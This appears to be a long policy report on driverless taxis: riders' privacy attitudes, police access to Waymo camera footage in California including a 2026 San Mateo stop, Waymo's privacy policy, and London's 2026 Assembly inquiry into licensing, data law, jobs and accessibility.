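Other riders did not know what they were accepting. One man believed the cabin camera was only for calls and recorded nothing. He thought companies should ideally not store cabin data at all, so he was unworried partly because he was mistaken. Another rider wondered whether staff could watch any car live whenever they liked, or only after an incident. Riders wanted the companies to explain such things in advance. They mostly accepted recording that helped find lost property, catch smokers or keep passengers safe, and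 their worries were mainly about leaks.

*Privacy Perceptions in Sensor-Powered Smart Vehicle Cabins* (Li, Yu and Yang, 2026) helps explain the preference for a camera over a driver. The researchers interviewed 18 people aged 22 to 34, nearly all with driving experience in China and Canada, for about 100 minutes each. The invitation did not mention privacy, but the researchers explained what each kind of cabin sensor collects, its purpose and its privacy risks, so the participants knew more than most riders do. Participants discussed their own car, a rented one and a ride-hailing trip, both as owners and as people using somebody else's car.

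For these 18 people, privacy in a car often depended on who else was in it, how far they trusted those people and whether there was social pressure to accept the sensors. Some people shielded their phone screens or held back in conversation. Those who did not own the car also had to consider people who were absent, such as its owner or the next renter. A robotaxi passenger is always in that position. She has no driver, but she still relies on a company whose staff she will never meet.

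Price may affect who rides more than any of this does. Cai and Wang (2026), in *From Trial to Deployment*, analysed 336 questionnaires from Wuhan, where they estimated Apollo Go's subsidised fares at about a third of taxi prices. They handed out some questionnaires at pick-up points in October 2024 and collected the rest online in March 2025. Respondents ranked a robotaxi, a taxi, public transport and a private car for ten realistic trips. The researchers then used structural equation modelling, a statistical method that groups related answers into underlying attitudes and estimates how each attitude affects choices.

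The strongest predictors of choosing a robotaxi were sensitivity to cost and the intention to use one. The second is unsurprising, since people who intend to use a robotaxi tend to choose one. Trust, which the model combined with support for government policy, had a less clear-cut effect. None of the six attitudes in the model was about privacy. The paper's summary calls the respondents actual users, but only 60.1% had ridden in an Apollo Go car, and more than 80% were in their twenties or thirties. The survey did not ask about recording, so it is not evidence that riders have considered the recording and accepted it.

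### Consent, resignation or ignorance

People can show little concern about recording for at least three reasons. They may consent, which means they know roughly what a company records, could refuse without giving up too much, and agree anyway. They may be resigned, which means they would like more control but think that refusing is pointless or impossible. The communication scholars Nora Draper and Joseph Turow call this "digital resignation", and Perry and Ammari use the term for the drivers they studied. Or they may be ignorant, which means they would object to the recording but don't know about it, or don't know what it can reveal.

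All three can produce the same answer in a poll, but they predict different reactions if somebody explains the recording or offers an easy way to refuse it.

| Reason for low concern | If people learn what the data can reveal | If people get an easy way to refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consent | Few change their minds | Few use it |
| Resignation | They may worry more but carry on as before | Many use it |
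| Ignorance | Many change their minds | Few use it until they learn more |

Cai and Xiong's experiment is the best test of the middle column because they assigned people to groups at random. A control group of 128 decided whether to share data for each service. Another 128 first picked out what a company could infer from the data, which made them think about privacy but did not give them the answers. A third group of 125 did the same and then saw which of their choices were right.

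For the safety services, both exercises made people see more risk relative to the benefits, but only the group that saw the right answers became less willing than the control group to share the data. Thinking about privacy without learning anything new had no detectable effect on what people would share, so some of the control group's willingness seems to have depended on not knowing those answers. For the convenience services, neither exercise changed people's decisions, perhaps because many were already refusing.

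After the eight services, all participants decided whether to share biometric data that the car would use to monitor their health. In the control group, 41% agreed, compared with 59% in the group that had seen the right answers. Seeing the answers may have made people feel better able to judge the risk, or made them trust the survey more. Whatever the reason, the experiment doesn't support the simple expectation that people will share less when they know more about what data can reveal.

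People's confidence in their decisions was also about the same in every group, at just over 4 out of 5, even among those who had received no information. An interviewee who says firmly that the recording doesn't bother him may therefore have misunderstood what it involves.

Perry and Ammari argue that their drivers' indifference comes from persuasion by the companies, not ignorance, but their interviews give some reason to doubt this. Of the 16 drivers, only the privacy researcher got her data from Tesla, and she had not expected so much detail. It included when the doors opened and closed and the car's speed for every second. If a specialist was surprised, the other 15 probably knew less. Even so, she struggled to name a specific harm the data could do her.

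Resignation describes some of the people in these studies, such as the privacy researcher with her cabin camera and the Chinese rider who saw no way to opt out. It does not describe a driver who has thought about the trade and likes it, and Perry and Ammari accept that some of their participants may have made an informed choice. The British survey also counts against resignation as a general explanation. Large majorities accepted the use of data for crash investigation but refused it for advertising, and people who had given up on privacy would have little reason to distinguish between the two.

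The evidence on opting out is thinner. More than half of the people surveyed by Bloom and colleagues said they would take the trouble to opt out, as we would expect if people were resigned to being recorded, but none of them had to do it. Real products rarely let people refuse the recording and keep the service. A Tesla owner can turn down Full Self-Driving and a rider can take a bus, but both have to give up the whole service to avoid one camera. When people accept the service, it is impossible to tell whether they accept the camera or merely put up with it.

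A robotaxi company could cheaply test whether riders accept cabin recording out of consent, resignation or ignorance. It could add a switch to its app that stops it from storing the recordings unless there is an incident, and tell a randomly chosen half of its riders what the recordings contain. If hardly anyone in either half used the switch, that would be good evidence of consent. Heavy use in both halves would suggest resignation, and heavy use only among the informed riders would suggest ignorance. Companies have a motive not to run the test, because the recordings protect them when a passenger complains, but a regulator could require it as a condition of a permit.

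No such test exists for bystanders, who have no app and no ride to turn down, so their silence can't count as consent. They are also the least studied group, since the 2026 interviews were with people who drive or ride in cars.

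## Police use of robotaxi video in California

Most Britons in the 2022 survey accepted police use of AV data in principle, and San Francisco detectives were already requesting such data by then.

### The first warrants, 2021 to 2023

In December 2021 a robber shot and killed Ahmed Yusufi, who drove for Uber in San Francisco. Detectives reviewing local security video saw a grey Dodge Charger that they believed the killer was driving, and several Waymo cars passing at about the same time. Sergeant Phillip Gordon asked a judge for a warrant covering hours of Waymo's recordings from that morning. The judge quickly agreed and Waymo supplied the video, but its cars had not filmed the Charger. Prosecutors won a conviction without Waymo's video.

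Police use of robotaxi video became widely known in May 2022, when VICE published *San Francisco Police Are Using Driverless Cars as Mobile Surveillance Cameras*. VICE had obtained a three-page police training guide on dealing with driverless cars through a public records request. In it, the department told officers that AVs record continuously and could help with leads, and added, "Investigations has already done this several times." Police in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo had been testing since 2017, had used such video before, but earlier reports described only rare cases involving traffic crimes.

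A year later, Bloomberg reporters went through court documents in San Francisco and in Arizona's Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, and counted nine warrants to Waymo and one to Cruise. The cases included burglaries, hit-and-runs, aggravated assaults and an attempted kidnapping. There may be more warrants, since judges may have sealed some. The Star's *Eyes everywhere* (2023) reprints the reporters' findings.

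Waymo told Bloomberg that it blurs faces and number plates in the video it gives the police, to protect bystanders. Two of the San Francisco burglary warrants mentioned this "fogging" and asked for a "true and accurate depiction" of the recordings. It is unclear whether the police got one. Blurring is weak protection if Waymo keeps an unblurred original, because a judge can order the company to produce it.

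Police can also use the video to clear people. In 2022 a teenager in Mesa, Arizona, said that as she tried to get into a Waymo car, a man offered to charge her phone and then tried to force her into his vehicle. The Waymo's video contradicted her account. Detective Trisha Jackson saw no evidence of a crime and said the footage let her close the case sooner.

### The Los Angeles hit-and-run and the missing totals

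In April 2025 the Los Angeles Police Department was looking for a driver who had hit a pedestrian and fled. A passing Waymo car had filmed the hit-and-run. Criminal Legal News' *Driverless Vehicles Are the Newest Mass Surveillance Tool of Law Enforcement* reports that the department got a warrant for the video and then posted it on YouTube to ask the public for help. A warrant controls how the police get a video, but this one didn't stop the department from publishing it. 404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car* noted that the clip carried the label "Waymo Confidential Commercial Information".

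The public doesn't know how many requests have followed. Criminal Legal News says Waymo publishes transparency reports, but Gizmodo, citing Wired, reports that the company doesn't disclose how often it hands over footage. Requests often come with gag orders, according to Motor1's *Woman Gets In A Waymo—Then The Car Starts Interrogating Her*.

The nearest published figure is Google's total of nearly 290,000 government requests for user information worldwide in the first half of 2025. Google disclosed some information in more than 80% of cases. *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) reports that this total includes Waymo, but it doesn't show how many requests Waymo received. Waymo's San Francisco fleet has grown roughly fivefold since Bloomberg counted the warrants, so there is far more video for police to request.

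### The San Mateo case

On Monday 6 July 2026, Waymo contacted the police without waiting for a request. Two 15-year-old boys were riding through San Mateo, south of San Francisco. At around 2:10 pm a Waymo representative called the police to report that two passengers seemed drunk and were shooting out of the car (Phan, 2026, *Waymo calls San Mateo police on teens for drinking, shooting toy guns*). The company had seen this on the cabin camera. KTVU's *Teens detained in San Mateo after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns* (2026) reports that the police were told the passengers were raising and lowering a black firearm, passing it back and forth and hiding it from passers-by, and that the caller had seen it recoil.

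Someone at Waymo kept watching and updating the officers. The company disabled the car, which stopped in a shopping centre car park, and told the boys the car was having trouble. Police called this a ruse that gave them time to get into position. About half a dozen officers, with a police dog and their weapons raised, then ordered the boys out.

The gun turned out to be a toy that fires soft gel pellets called Orbeez, and somebody seemed to have painted over it. Officers also found an open container of alcohol. Nobody was hurt, and the police handed the boys to their parents without arresting them. The police asked Waymo for the cabin video, and prosecutors were still considering charges when local stations reported the case.

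A person called the police, although many headlines said the robotaxi did. It is less clear what drew that person's attention. Police said that Waymo's systems had detected behaviour that triggered a safety response, which suggests that software flagged the boys first. But the department's spokesperson, Jeanine Luna, also said she wasn't sure how the company had found out. Waymo has not explained. It declined to comment to KTVU, sending extracts from its policies, and did not answer NPR or ABC7. If software does the flagging, it may be checking every passenger on every ride, which is much more monitoring than staff looking in when somebody calls for help.

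Luna called the stop "wholly appropriate" because officers had received a report of a gun fired from a moving vehicle. She also said that the boys had every right to get out before the police came. That is a poor defence of the ruse, since the boys thought the car had broken down and did not know that anyone had called the police. The report was reasonable given what the camera showed, but it was wrong about the gun, and armed officers acted on it. A company that reports its passengers based on video will sometimes be wrong, and the passengers bear most of the risk.

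In interviews with Neuman for NPR, two experts gave qualified views of Waymo. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist at the University of Toronto, compared the cabin camera to a taxi driver's glance in the rear-view mirror and thought some supervision made sense. The comparison fits live monitoring, but a mirror keeps no recording for prosecutors to review. Irina Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics program at Santa Clara University and has used the cars herself, placed them in an ethical grey area because being alone in a car makes people think it is private.

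Alessandro Acquisti, a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management, pointed out that carriers may already have legal duties to report danger or protect people. He would object if companies used those duties as a pretext for collecting identifiable data indiscriminately, and he doubted that passengers are fully informed about how a company will use their data. Mehta makes a similar legal point in *When Your Self-driving Cab Calls the Cops on You*, writing that riders may have consented by clicking through the terms, but few expect a company to stop their ride and report them.

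### Four ways video reaches the police

Video can leave a company by four main routes, with very different checks.

| Route | Who starts it | What it takes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary report | The company | Only the company's own judgement | San Mateo, 2026 |
| Emergency request | Police | A claim of imminent danger, which the company weighs | Cruise said in 2023 that it answered these |
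| Subpoena | A prosecutor, court or government agency | Relevance to a case, without probable cause | Cruise said in 2022 that it accepted these |
| Search warrant | Police, through a judge | Probable cause and a description of what they want | The Yusufi murder |

Probable cause means a reasonable basis for believing that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The warrant rule comes from the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits the government, so it doesn't stop a private company from looking at its own recordings and calling the police. The San Mateo case started out that way, but that may have changed during the call, when Waymo relayed live updates and, in Luna's words, disabled the vehicle "for us". A defence lawyer could argue that by then the company was acting on behalf of the police.

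Waymo says it generally requires a warrant or court order and narrows or rejects requests that are too broad. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said so in 2025 and again in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Says It Considers Footage Requests Through Formal Legal Process*. Techdirt's *Waymo Tells Cops* objects that "court order" covers many documents that offer less protection than a warrant. It also points to the third-party doctrine, a line of Supreme Court rulings under which people lose much of their constitutional protection for records they have given to a business. Under that doctrine, police might get route or trip records without a warrant. The Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine in 2018, when it required a warrant for a week of phone location records, but it hasn't ruled on robotaxi rides.

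Waymo's promise also applies only to requests, not to data the company volunteers. Its policies allow it to share data to protect the safety of riders and others, and the company cited this provision after San Mateo.

Some investigations stall when the company does insist on a warrant. The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026) describes crashes around Phoenix in which other drivers hit Waymo's cars and fled. Of 88 Waymo crashes reported to the police there between September 2020 and December 2024, 43 were hit-and-runs. In several, officers repeatedly asked for video, never received it and let the case lapse. In one 2023 case in Chandler, the police already had a passenger's photograph of the fleeing car's number plate.

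A former prosecutor suspected that Waymo was protecting itself from liability, and Missy Cummings of George Mason University suggested that video might show the cars braking for things that aren't there. Neither offered evidence. The simplest explanation is that the officers asked informally and the company followed its rule. Getting a warrant is a lot of work over a dented bumper, so a rule that protects bystanders in serious cases can also let careless drivers escape consequences in minor ones. Still, it's odd that Waymo would be so strict with video of a crime against its own car and so quick to report its passengers. Urgency explains most of the difference, since there's no time to get a warrant when someone has a gun in a moving car.

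### What Waymo's privacy policy allows

Waymo (2026) last updated its privacy policy on 25 August, seven weeks after the San Mateo stop. Under the policy, the company records video inside the car during every trip, but records sound only during voice calls with support staff or when a rider turns on the microphones. If staff told the San Mateo boys about the supposed breakdown in such a call, the company may also have audio of them.

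An earlier version of the policy's paragraph on cameras and microphones covered only the cabin. The current version adds that outside cameras detect things around the car and outside microphones listen for sirens, with safeguards meant to limit the collection of human voices.

Waymo states on its support page, quoted in Petrow-Cohen's *Waymo calls cops on passengers, delivers them to Calif. police*, that staff may watch live video in urgent circumstances. Waymo also states there that it doesn't use facial recognition to identify people, but this policy doesn't limit what the police could do with a clear picture of a face.

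Police can only get video that a company still has, and Waymo sets no fixed period for keeping it. Waymo keeps account details and trip history while an account is open, and may keep other information for investigations, disputes, safety or product improvement, for no longer than "reasonably necessary". A rider can't tell from these terms whether last month's cabin video still exists. Criminal Legal News, citing unnamed privacy researchers, reports that most AV companies keep data for weeks to months.

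In its policy, Waymo does not promise to blur faces before giving video to American police. The only source for such blurring is the company's 2023 statement to Bloomberg. In Britain, Waymo commits in writing to blur the video it sends to people who ask for footage that its outside cameras may have taken of them. It sends about 30 seconds if they can give an exact time and place. Californians also have a legal right to see their personal information, but Waymo's tools for this are built around an account.

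The rules on training are loose. Waymo may use riders' information for research and to develop and improve its products, which is broad enough to cover training its software. Its section for Europe more explicitly lists camera and microphone data among the material it uses to map roads and to test and improve its vehicles. Axios reported in *Self-driving cars could be potential crime witnesses* (2022) that companies store huge collections of images so that their cars can learn to drive better. Companies keep images of bystanders because they help to train the cars, and police can obtain those images with a warrant.

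Cabin video is harder to justify as training material, because the car doesn't need it to drive. In April 2025, according to Gizmodo, a researcher found an unreleased Waymo page that described using cabin video to train AI models and sell advertising, and offered a way to opt out. Waymo replied that its machine-learning systems are "not designed to use this data to identify individual people", TechSpot reported. The current policy lists identifiers and online activity, not video, as the data Waymo may "share" with or "sell" to advertising partners. But Waymo also draws inferences from what it collects to personalise advertisements, and the policy doesn't exclude cabin video from that.

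### Solved crimes and safer passengers

A robotaxi may have the only video of a hit-and-run at night, and the victim is often a pedestrian or cyclist, one of the people the cameras are said to threaten. The Mesa case is another good argument for police access, because without the video an innocent man might have spent weeks under suspicion.

It's harder to show that the video solves many crimes. In the Yusufi case it was useless, and it's unclear from the Los Angeles reports whether anyone identified the driver. EVwire describes a man who took a Waymo car to a San Francisco yoga studio, loaded it with stolen clothes and rode away in it. Nearly six months later the police had not found him, despite the cabin cameras and an account linked to a payment card. Some requests must have helped, but there are too few published cases to tell how often.

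The evidence that monitoring protects passengers is better. In December 2025 a woman on her way to hospital in San Francisco gave birth in a Waymo car. Fortune (2025) reported that support staff had noticed "unusual activity", called to check on her and alerted 911. A driverless car has no driver to notice when a passenger collapses, so somebody has to be able to look in. Monitoring also produces false alarms. Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* describes emergency calls about riders who were only dozing.

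A company could let staff see the cabin live in an emergency and still delete all other video within a day or two. It would lose some evidence about damage and disputes, but riders would keep nearly all of the safety benefit.

### Bystanders, protests and immigration enforcement

A warrant for hours of video from a robotaxi fleet covers everyone who was on the street, not only the suspect. Shop cameras raise the same problem, but police have to find each shop and ask its owner. With robotaxis, they can go to one company with a large store of video and a team for handling requests. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, told Bloomberg that when a company collects a lot of data on people, the police will eventually seek it. His colleague Adam Schwartz worried most about combining moving cameras with fixed ones. In one San Francisco hit-and-run,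 police learned from a Google Nest home camera that a Waymo car had passed the scene.

John McCammon, whose San Francisco apartment was one of several that burglars broke into, told Bloomberg that he was wary of giving the police a new tool, although they had sought Waymo's video to solve his case. Some residents who wrote to state regulators in 2023 feared that companies would give video to the police, before most people knew of any such cases.

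Fear that police will use robotaxi video is strongest around protests, where there is the least evidence of it. In June 2025, people protesting against federal immigration raids in Los Angeles damaged at least six Waymo cars (Mathews, 2025, *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests*). Neuman writes that they were apparently angry that the police could use the cars' video, but that there is no evidence that they did. The protesters' worry was plausible, since EFF had already sued San Francisco's police for using a business district's live cameras to watch protesters, and Los Angeles police had published Waymo video two months earlier.

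California's sanctuary law keeps local police out of most immigration work, but it does not bind federal agents or private companies. Federal immigration officers can seek robotaxi video with an administrative subpoena, which an agency official signs without a judge. A company can refuse, and the agency must then go to court to enforce the subpoena. Under its stated rule, Waymo should refuse, because such a subpoena is not a warrant or a court order. But its privacy policy allows disclosure in response to any "legal process, or governmental request". None of the known cases involves immigration officers, but so little is disclosed that this is weak evidence that no such cases exist.

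### State law and the proposals of 2026

California has no law specifically on police access to robotaxi video. The closest is its Electronic Communications Privacy Act, in force since 2016. Under the act, police generally need a warrant, except in emergencies, to make a service provider hand over electronic communications, or to make anyone other than a device's rightful holder hand over the data on it. The act suits phones and email, but it's debatable whether it covers video of a street, because a street scene isn't a communication and the company is itself the device's rightful holder. If the act doesn't apply, Waymo's insistence on a warrant is partly company policy, which Waymo could change.

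Other state laws deal with parts of the problem. The Vehicle Code requires an AV to store its sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the data must be kept for three years. The DMV requires operators either to tell passengers what personal information they collect beyond what the car needs to drive safely, or to anonymize that information. This rule doesn't cover bystanders. California also bans recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent, which may be one reason Waymo leaves the cabin microphones off by default.

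The Public Utilities Commission requires a passenger safety plan from each driverless service. Waymo submitted a new version in January with *Advice Letter 0004* (2026). The main changes listed include an on-screen button for urgent help, replacement rides after an interrupted trip and more training for first responders. None of them covers when staff may report a passenger to the police. The commission could ask Waymo to specify this without a new law, as it already reviews how the company responds to emergencies.

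Legal changes in 2026, such as California's new traffic notices for driverless cars, have mostly concerned how the cars drive. That summer, after a series of traffic jams involving Waymo's cars, Representative Kevin Mullin, whose district includes San Mateo, announced a federal bill. KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* describes it as a measure on company hotlines and training for first responders. The bill would help a fire chief move a stalled car, but KQED's description does not mention who may see the car's video. A first step would be to require operators to publish how many requests for video they receive, from which agencies, and how often they comply. Google, Waymo's sister company, already publishes such totals for its own users, so Waymo could probably do the same.

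## London's 2026 survey and inquiry into driverless taxis

Londoners were already debating driverless taxis in 2026, though none yet carried passengers in the city. Companies were testing AVs there with a person at the wheel, and Waymo had 100 cars in the city by May. The British government had planned to allow small services without a safety driver from that spring. On 22 May the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the Mayor, published the terms of an inquiry, *Autonomous Passenger Vehicles in London* (2026). Its Transport Committee held hearings in June and July, collected written evidence and commissioned a poll.

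### What Londoners told YouGov

YouGov questioned 1,053 adults online between 12 and 19 June and weighted the answers to represent all adult Londoners. The Greater London Authority (GLA) published the results as *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026). It found that 42% opposed driverless taxis in principle, including 23% strongly, and 29% supported them, including 7% strongly. Another 23% were neutral and 6% didn't know. The margin of error for a sample this size is about three points, so the gap between opponents and supporters is very unlikely to be due to chance.

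Another 29% said they were likely to use such a service, and 39% said they were very unlikely to. An earlier poll by the car data firm HPI found that 79% of Londoners would not trust a driverless car or feel comfortable in one. HPI's published results have no middle group, which may be why its figure is so much higher than YouGov's.

Men, people aged 35 to 49, Asian Londoners, inner Londoners, private renters and those in middle-class occupations were more likely to support the cars. Men were also more supportive than women in American polls.

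YouGov then asked for people's main concerns and let them choose up to three.

| Concern | Share who chose it |
| --- | --- |
| Ability to respond to unexpected situations, such as emergencies | 48% |
| Road danger or risk of collisions | 41% |
| System failure or technical problems | 39% |
| Absence of a human driver | 28% |
| The technology being new and not yet fully tested | 28% |
| Job losses, for example among taxi and private hire drivers | 25% |
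| Cybersecurity or hacking | 13% |
| Cost | 12% |
| Privacy or personal data collection | 7% |
| Increased congestion | 6% |
| Other | 1% |
| Don't know | 2% |
| No concerns | 4% |

The top answer is close to the edge cases that worry experts, and it describes the failures in San Francisco's power cut and at California's roadworks better than "risk of collisions" does. Londoners had no local experience of such failures, so they may have been reasoning from news reports or common sense. Disabled and White Londoners were more likely than others to choose the top answer, and women were more likely than men to choose road danger.

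### Why 7% and 17% are compatible

Only 7% of Londoners chose privacy as a main concern, but 73% said they would trust the companies little (34%) or not at all (39%) to collect and analyse their personal data. Another 17% would trust them a great deal or a fair amount, and 10% didn't know. At least 66% of Londoners therefore distrusted the companies with their data but did not choose privacy as a main concern.

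The two results are consistent because the trust question asked people to judge the companies, while the list let them choose only three concerns. Someone who expects a robotaxi firm to misuse her data may still worry more that the car will hit her. The list also gave safety an advantage, because four of its ten named concerns (unexpected situations, collisions, technical failure and untested technology) were about whether the cars work. Those four received 63% of all the choices. A person worried about data theft might also have picked hacking instead of privacy.

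Distrust may also matter little to people who never plan to ride, and 61% of Londoners thought they were unlikely to use the service. The trust question was about "your personal data", which many people would take to mean an account, a payment card and a list of trips. Neither question mentioned street video. The poll therefore shows that few Londoners rank privacy first and most don't trust the companies, but not how they feel about a car filming them on the pavement.

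The figures on job losses also call for caution, because YouGov and Pew asked different questions. A quarter of Londoners told YouGov that job losses were among their three biggest worries, whereas 83% of Americans told Pew in 2021 that they expected job losses.

### Who may license a driverless taxi

Transport for London (TfL), which runs the city's buses and Underground, also licenses its taxis and private hire vehicles. A taxi, or black cab, can pick up passengers on the street, while a private hire vehicle, such as an Uber, must be booked. TfL doesn't have the same power over driverless services, and its role depends on what the AV is doing.

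| Activity | Permission needed | TfL's role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing without passengers | None beyond ordinary traffic law, insurance and a roadworthy car | No say, though the government encourages companies to work with it |
| Carrying passengers with a licensed driver in the seat | Private hire licences | Issues the licences |
| Carrying passengers with no driver | A national permit | Must consent before the permit is issued |

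Testers follow a government code of practice that isn't legally binding. The code and the law both require a licensed driver who is ready, able and willing to take control. This person may be outside the vehicle, according to *Driverless cars in London* (Lewis, 2026), a research paper for the Assembly.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 created the national permit, called an Automated Passenger Services permit. Companies have been able to apply since 15 May 2026, when regulations on matters such as fees, suspension and appeals took effect. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) decides on applications on behalf of the transport secretary. The rest of the act is due to take effect in the second half of 2027, and the government treats the period before that as a pilot.

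A Department for Transport official explained the arrangement to the committee in a letter of 23 June, *Automated passenger services permitting in London* (Connick, 2026). The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in Britain, had recommended a national permit because existing licences assume a driver. A car club hires out vehicles and a private hire firm supplies a driver, but this difference disappears when the hired car drives itself. The department also wanted the same safety standards everywhere. Local authorities would keep influence because permits would need their consent.

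TfL can stop a driverless taxi service from starting by refusing consent, whereas San Francisco's transport agency could only protest to state regulators, who overruled it. But TfL can use this power only once. Its strategy director, Christina Calderato, told the committee that TfL could not attach conditions to a permit it did not issue and had "no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street" (Wright, 2026, *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout*). If the cars began blocking buses, TfL would have to ask the DVSA to act. TfL therefore has a good reason to be slow to consent.

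A car's software is the same in Leeds as in London, so it makes sense for one national body to judge it. But the number of robotaxis a district can handle depends on its streets, which TfL knows better than a national agency does. Ministers could keep the safety decision and still let TfL limit fleet sizes.

### What the law says about data

The UK has no separate privacy code for AVs. Its general data protection law applies to any video in which a passenger or bystander can be identified. An operator doesn't need a bystander's consent, but it must have a lawful reason to record, tell people what it does, and keep the video no longer than necessary. Before monitoring public places on a large scale, it must assess the risks to the people it records. Facial recognition is subject to stricter rules.

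Anyone in the video can ask for a copy, but this right is hard to use because the person has to know which company's car passed and, for Waymo, exactly when.

A British company may give the police video without a warrant to help them prevent or detect a crime, though it can refuse until a court orders it to. Whether detectives in London could get robotaxi video just by asking would therefore depend largely on the operator's policy, much as it does in California. TfL could reasonably ask applicants to commit to requiring a court order.

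AV-specific rules focus more on safety data than on privacy. Under the code of practice, testers should keep recording systems running and share safety information. The 2026 regulations cover how information linked to permit conditions may be disclosed and used. TfL attaches no conditions, so it has to get its data through the DVSA or through a promise made before it consents.

Operators assured the committee that they would comply with data protection law, anonymise personal data where possible and delete it within a short time, according to *Transport Committee* (2026), Open Council Network's summary of the 24 June hearing. Software wrote the summary, so it is a better guide to the subjects discussed than to the exact wording. Two months later, Waymo's updated privacy policy still set no fixed period for keeping video.

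### What the operators promised

Three groups want to run driverless taxis in London. Wayve, a British company, is working with Uber, and Freenow, a taxi app owned by Lyft, is working with Baidu. Waymo plans its own service. All three groups gave evidence on 24 June.

The companies presented themselves as cautious. Wright reports in *How will 'robotaxis' work in London?* that they would start in selected inner and outer boroughs with licensed drivers on board, limit the number of cars, charge the same fares as now and help existing drivers move into support jobs. Sarah Gates of Wayve said the cars could meet unserved demand in outer London. According to Newham Citizen, Ben Loewenstein of Waymo argued that a car that always keeps to the speed limit has a "calming" influence on other drivers, and he called the British rules "arguably the most stringent" that any operator faces.

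Some of these promises conflict. Academics and consultants at the committee's 9 June hearing thought AVs could make travel easier for young and disabled people, but only if costs fell significantly and the cars connected with public transport, according to Open Council Network's summary. Charging today's fares protects drivers from being undercut, but it also removes the main way robotaxis could help people who can't afford a cab, so the companies could not keep both promises for long.

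Waymo and Freenow also said that their businesses depend on keeping cars busy, which would minimise empty miles. Waymo has the same incentive in California, where nearly half of its miles are still empty, so the incentive alone doesn't eliminate them. The fair comparison for London would be with the empty miles of its existing private hire fleet.

The operators relied on American crash records as evidence of safety, but witnesses and committee members doubted that these would apply in London. Waymo compares its cars with the average driver, while the British legal standard is a careful and competent driver, which is stricter. Waymo's large reductions in serious crashes might well meet that standard, but the company hasn't measured its cars against it.

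The committee also asked whether the cars might detect some people, such as children and ethnic minorities, less reliably than others. Siddartha Khastgir, who heads research on safe autonomy at the University of Warwick's manufacturing group, said regulators knew of the problem and that the images used to train the software must represent the whole population, including varied clothing and hairstyles. An overall crash rate could hide such a difference, because a small group's crashes barely affect the total.

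### Taxi and private hire drivers

Private hire drivers halted the 24 June hearing in protest while the companies were giving evidence, TaxiPoint's *DRIVERLESS RIDEHAIL* reports. The App Drivers' and Couriers' Union (ADCU) submitted evidence asking for a pause in the trials, according to TaxiPoint's *PAUSE CALLED*. It wanted public consultation, London-specific safety testing, assessments of the economic and equality effects, and an enforceable plan to support displaced workers. The GMB, a general union that also represents drivers, responded to the committee's report in October by urging TfL to ensure drivers are "not left behind", according to GMB London's *TfL urged to ensure London drivers are 'not left behind'*.

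The ADCU counts around 106,000 licensed private hire drivers in London, many of them over 40. Its general secretary, Cristina-Georgiana Ioanitescu, called AVs possibly the biggest threat to drivers' livelihoods in living memory, but also said, "We are not anti-technology". The union doubted that the new jobs would be in Britain because it expected many to be tied to data centres overseas.

A pilot of a dozen cars, each with a licensed driver, replaces no drivers, but the concern is what would follow if it succeeded. Unofficial estimates cited in the committee's terms of reference put Waymo's share of San Francisco's ride-hailing trips at about one in four in 2025, two years after it won permission to charge throughout the city. If robotaxis took a quarter of private hire work in London, and work per driver stayed the same, about 26,500 of the 106,000 drivers would lose their livelihoods.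 The loss could be smaller, because some robotaxi trips would be new ones, or larger, because lower demand would also cut the earnings of the remaining drivers.

The government expects AVs to create 38,000 jobs by the mid-2030s. Wolmar (2026), a long-standing sceptic, objects in *London is the big test for driverless cars* that nobody has explained how. Even if the forecast is right, new engineering, maintenance and support jobs across the country are little comfort to a 55-year-old driver in Newham. Committee members asked the companies whether the new roles would make up for the lost ones in the long run, and a retraining fund that operators could pay into was also suggested. David Lammy, a senior Labour politician, told critics that society could not "stand in the face of innovation". The ADCU replied that it had never tried to. It calls for a pause, which would delay the cars, but it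 also wants an enforceable plan for displaced workers, which is compatible with allowing the cars later.

### Disabled passengers

Navi Sunnia of Transport for All, a disability campaign group, and Rebecca Posner of the Research Institute for Disabled Consumers said in evidence that AVs could make some disabled people more independent, but only if companies designed both the car and the service for them from the start. They asked for automatic ramps, wheelchair fixing points and handholds that people can reach.

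A ramp solves only part of the problem, because taxi and private hire drivers also help passengers in and out, fold walking frames and fasten belts, which a driverless car can't do. San Francisco's disability groups split over robotaxis for the same reason. London starts from a different position, because every black cab must be able to carry a wheelchair. According to the committee, none of the AVs on trial could. If AVs took trade from black cabs, wheelchair users might have fewer accessible vehicles than they do today, even while other disabled passengers benefited.

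The 2024 act is weaker on accessibility than its critics would like. Before granting a permit, the government must consider whether the service is likely to improve understanding of how to design such services for older and disabled people. A company could meet that test with a service most wheelchair users can't board, as long as running it was likely to improve that understanding.

Sunnia and Posner wanted disabled people involved in designing, testing and regulating the cars, and the committee heard that TfL had so far had little contact with disability groups about them. Other campaigners doubt the whole project, and told Giles (2026), in *'Driverless cars don't see disabled people as people'*, that it diverts attention from making public transport accessible. Waymo and Wayve wouldn't otherwise spend their money on lifts at Underground stations, so the project would divert officials'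 time more than funds.

### Cyclists, pedestrians and traffic

Tom Bogdanowicz of the London Cycling Campaign talked more about congestion than collisions. The Mayor's Transport Strategy aims for 80% of trips to be on foot, by bicycle or by public transport, and for 10% to 15% less traffic. Bogdanowicz argued that a new kind of private car works against both aims unless it replaces existing car journeys or runs as a shared shuttle in outer London. MCIA, the motorcycle industry's trade body, made a similar request in writing, asking for driverless services to complement walking, cycling, public transport and motorcycles.

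The committee's chair, Caroline Russell, a Green, was also concerned about congestion. In her *Consultation response on automated passenger services permitting scheme*, she had objected in September 2025 that supporting AVs "bakes in priority for motor vehicles over other forms of transport". Her settled view is a reason to read the inquiry's conclusions with some care, but Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Reform members also sat on the committee.

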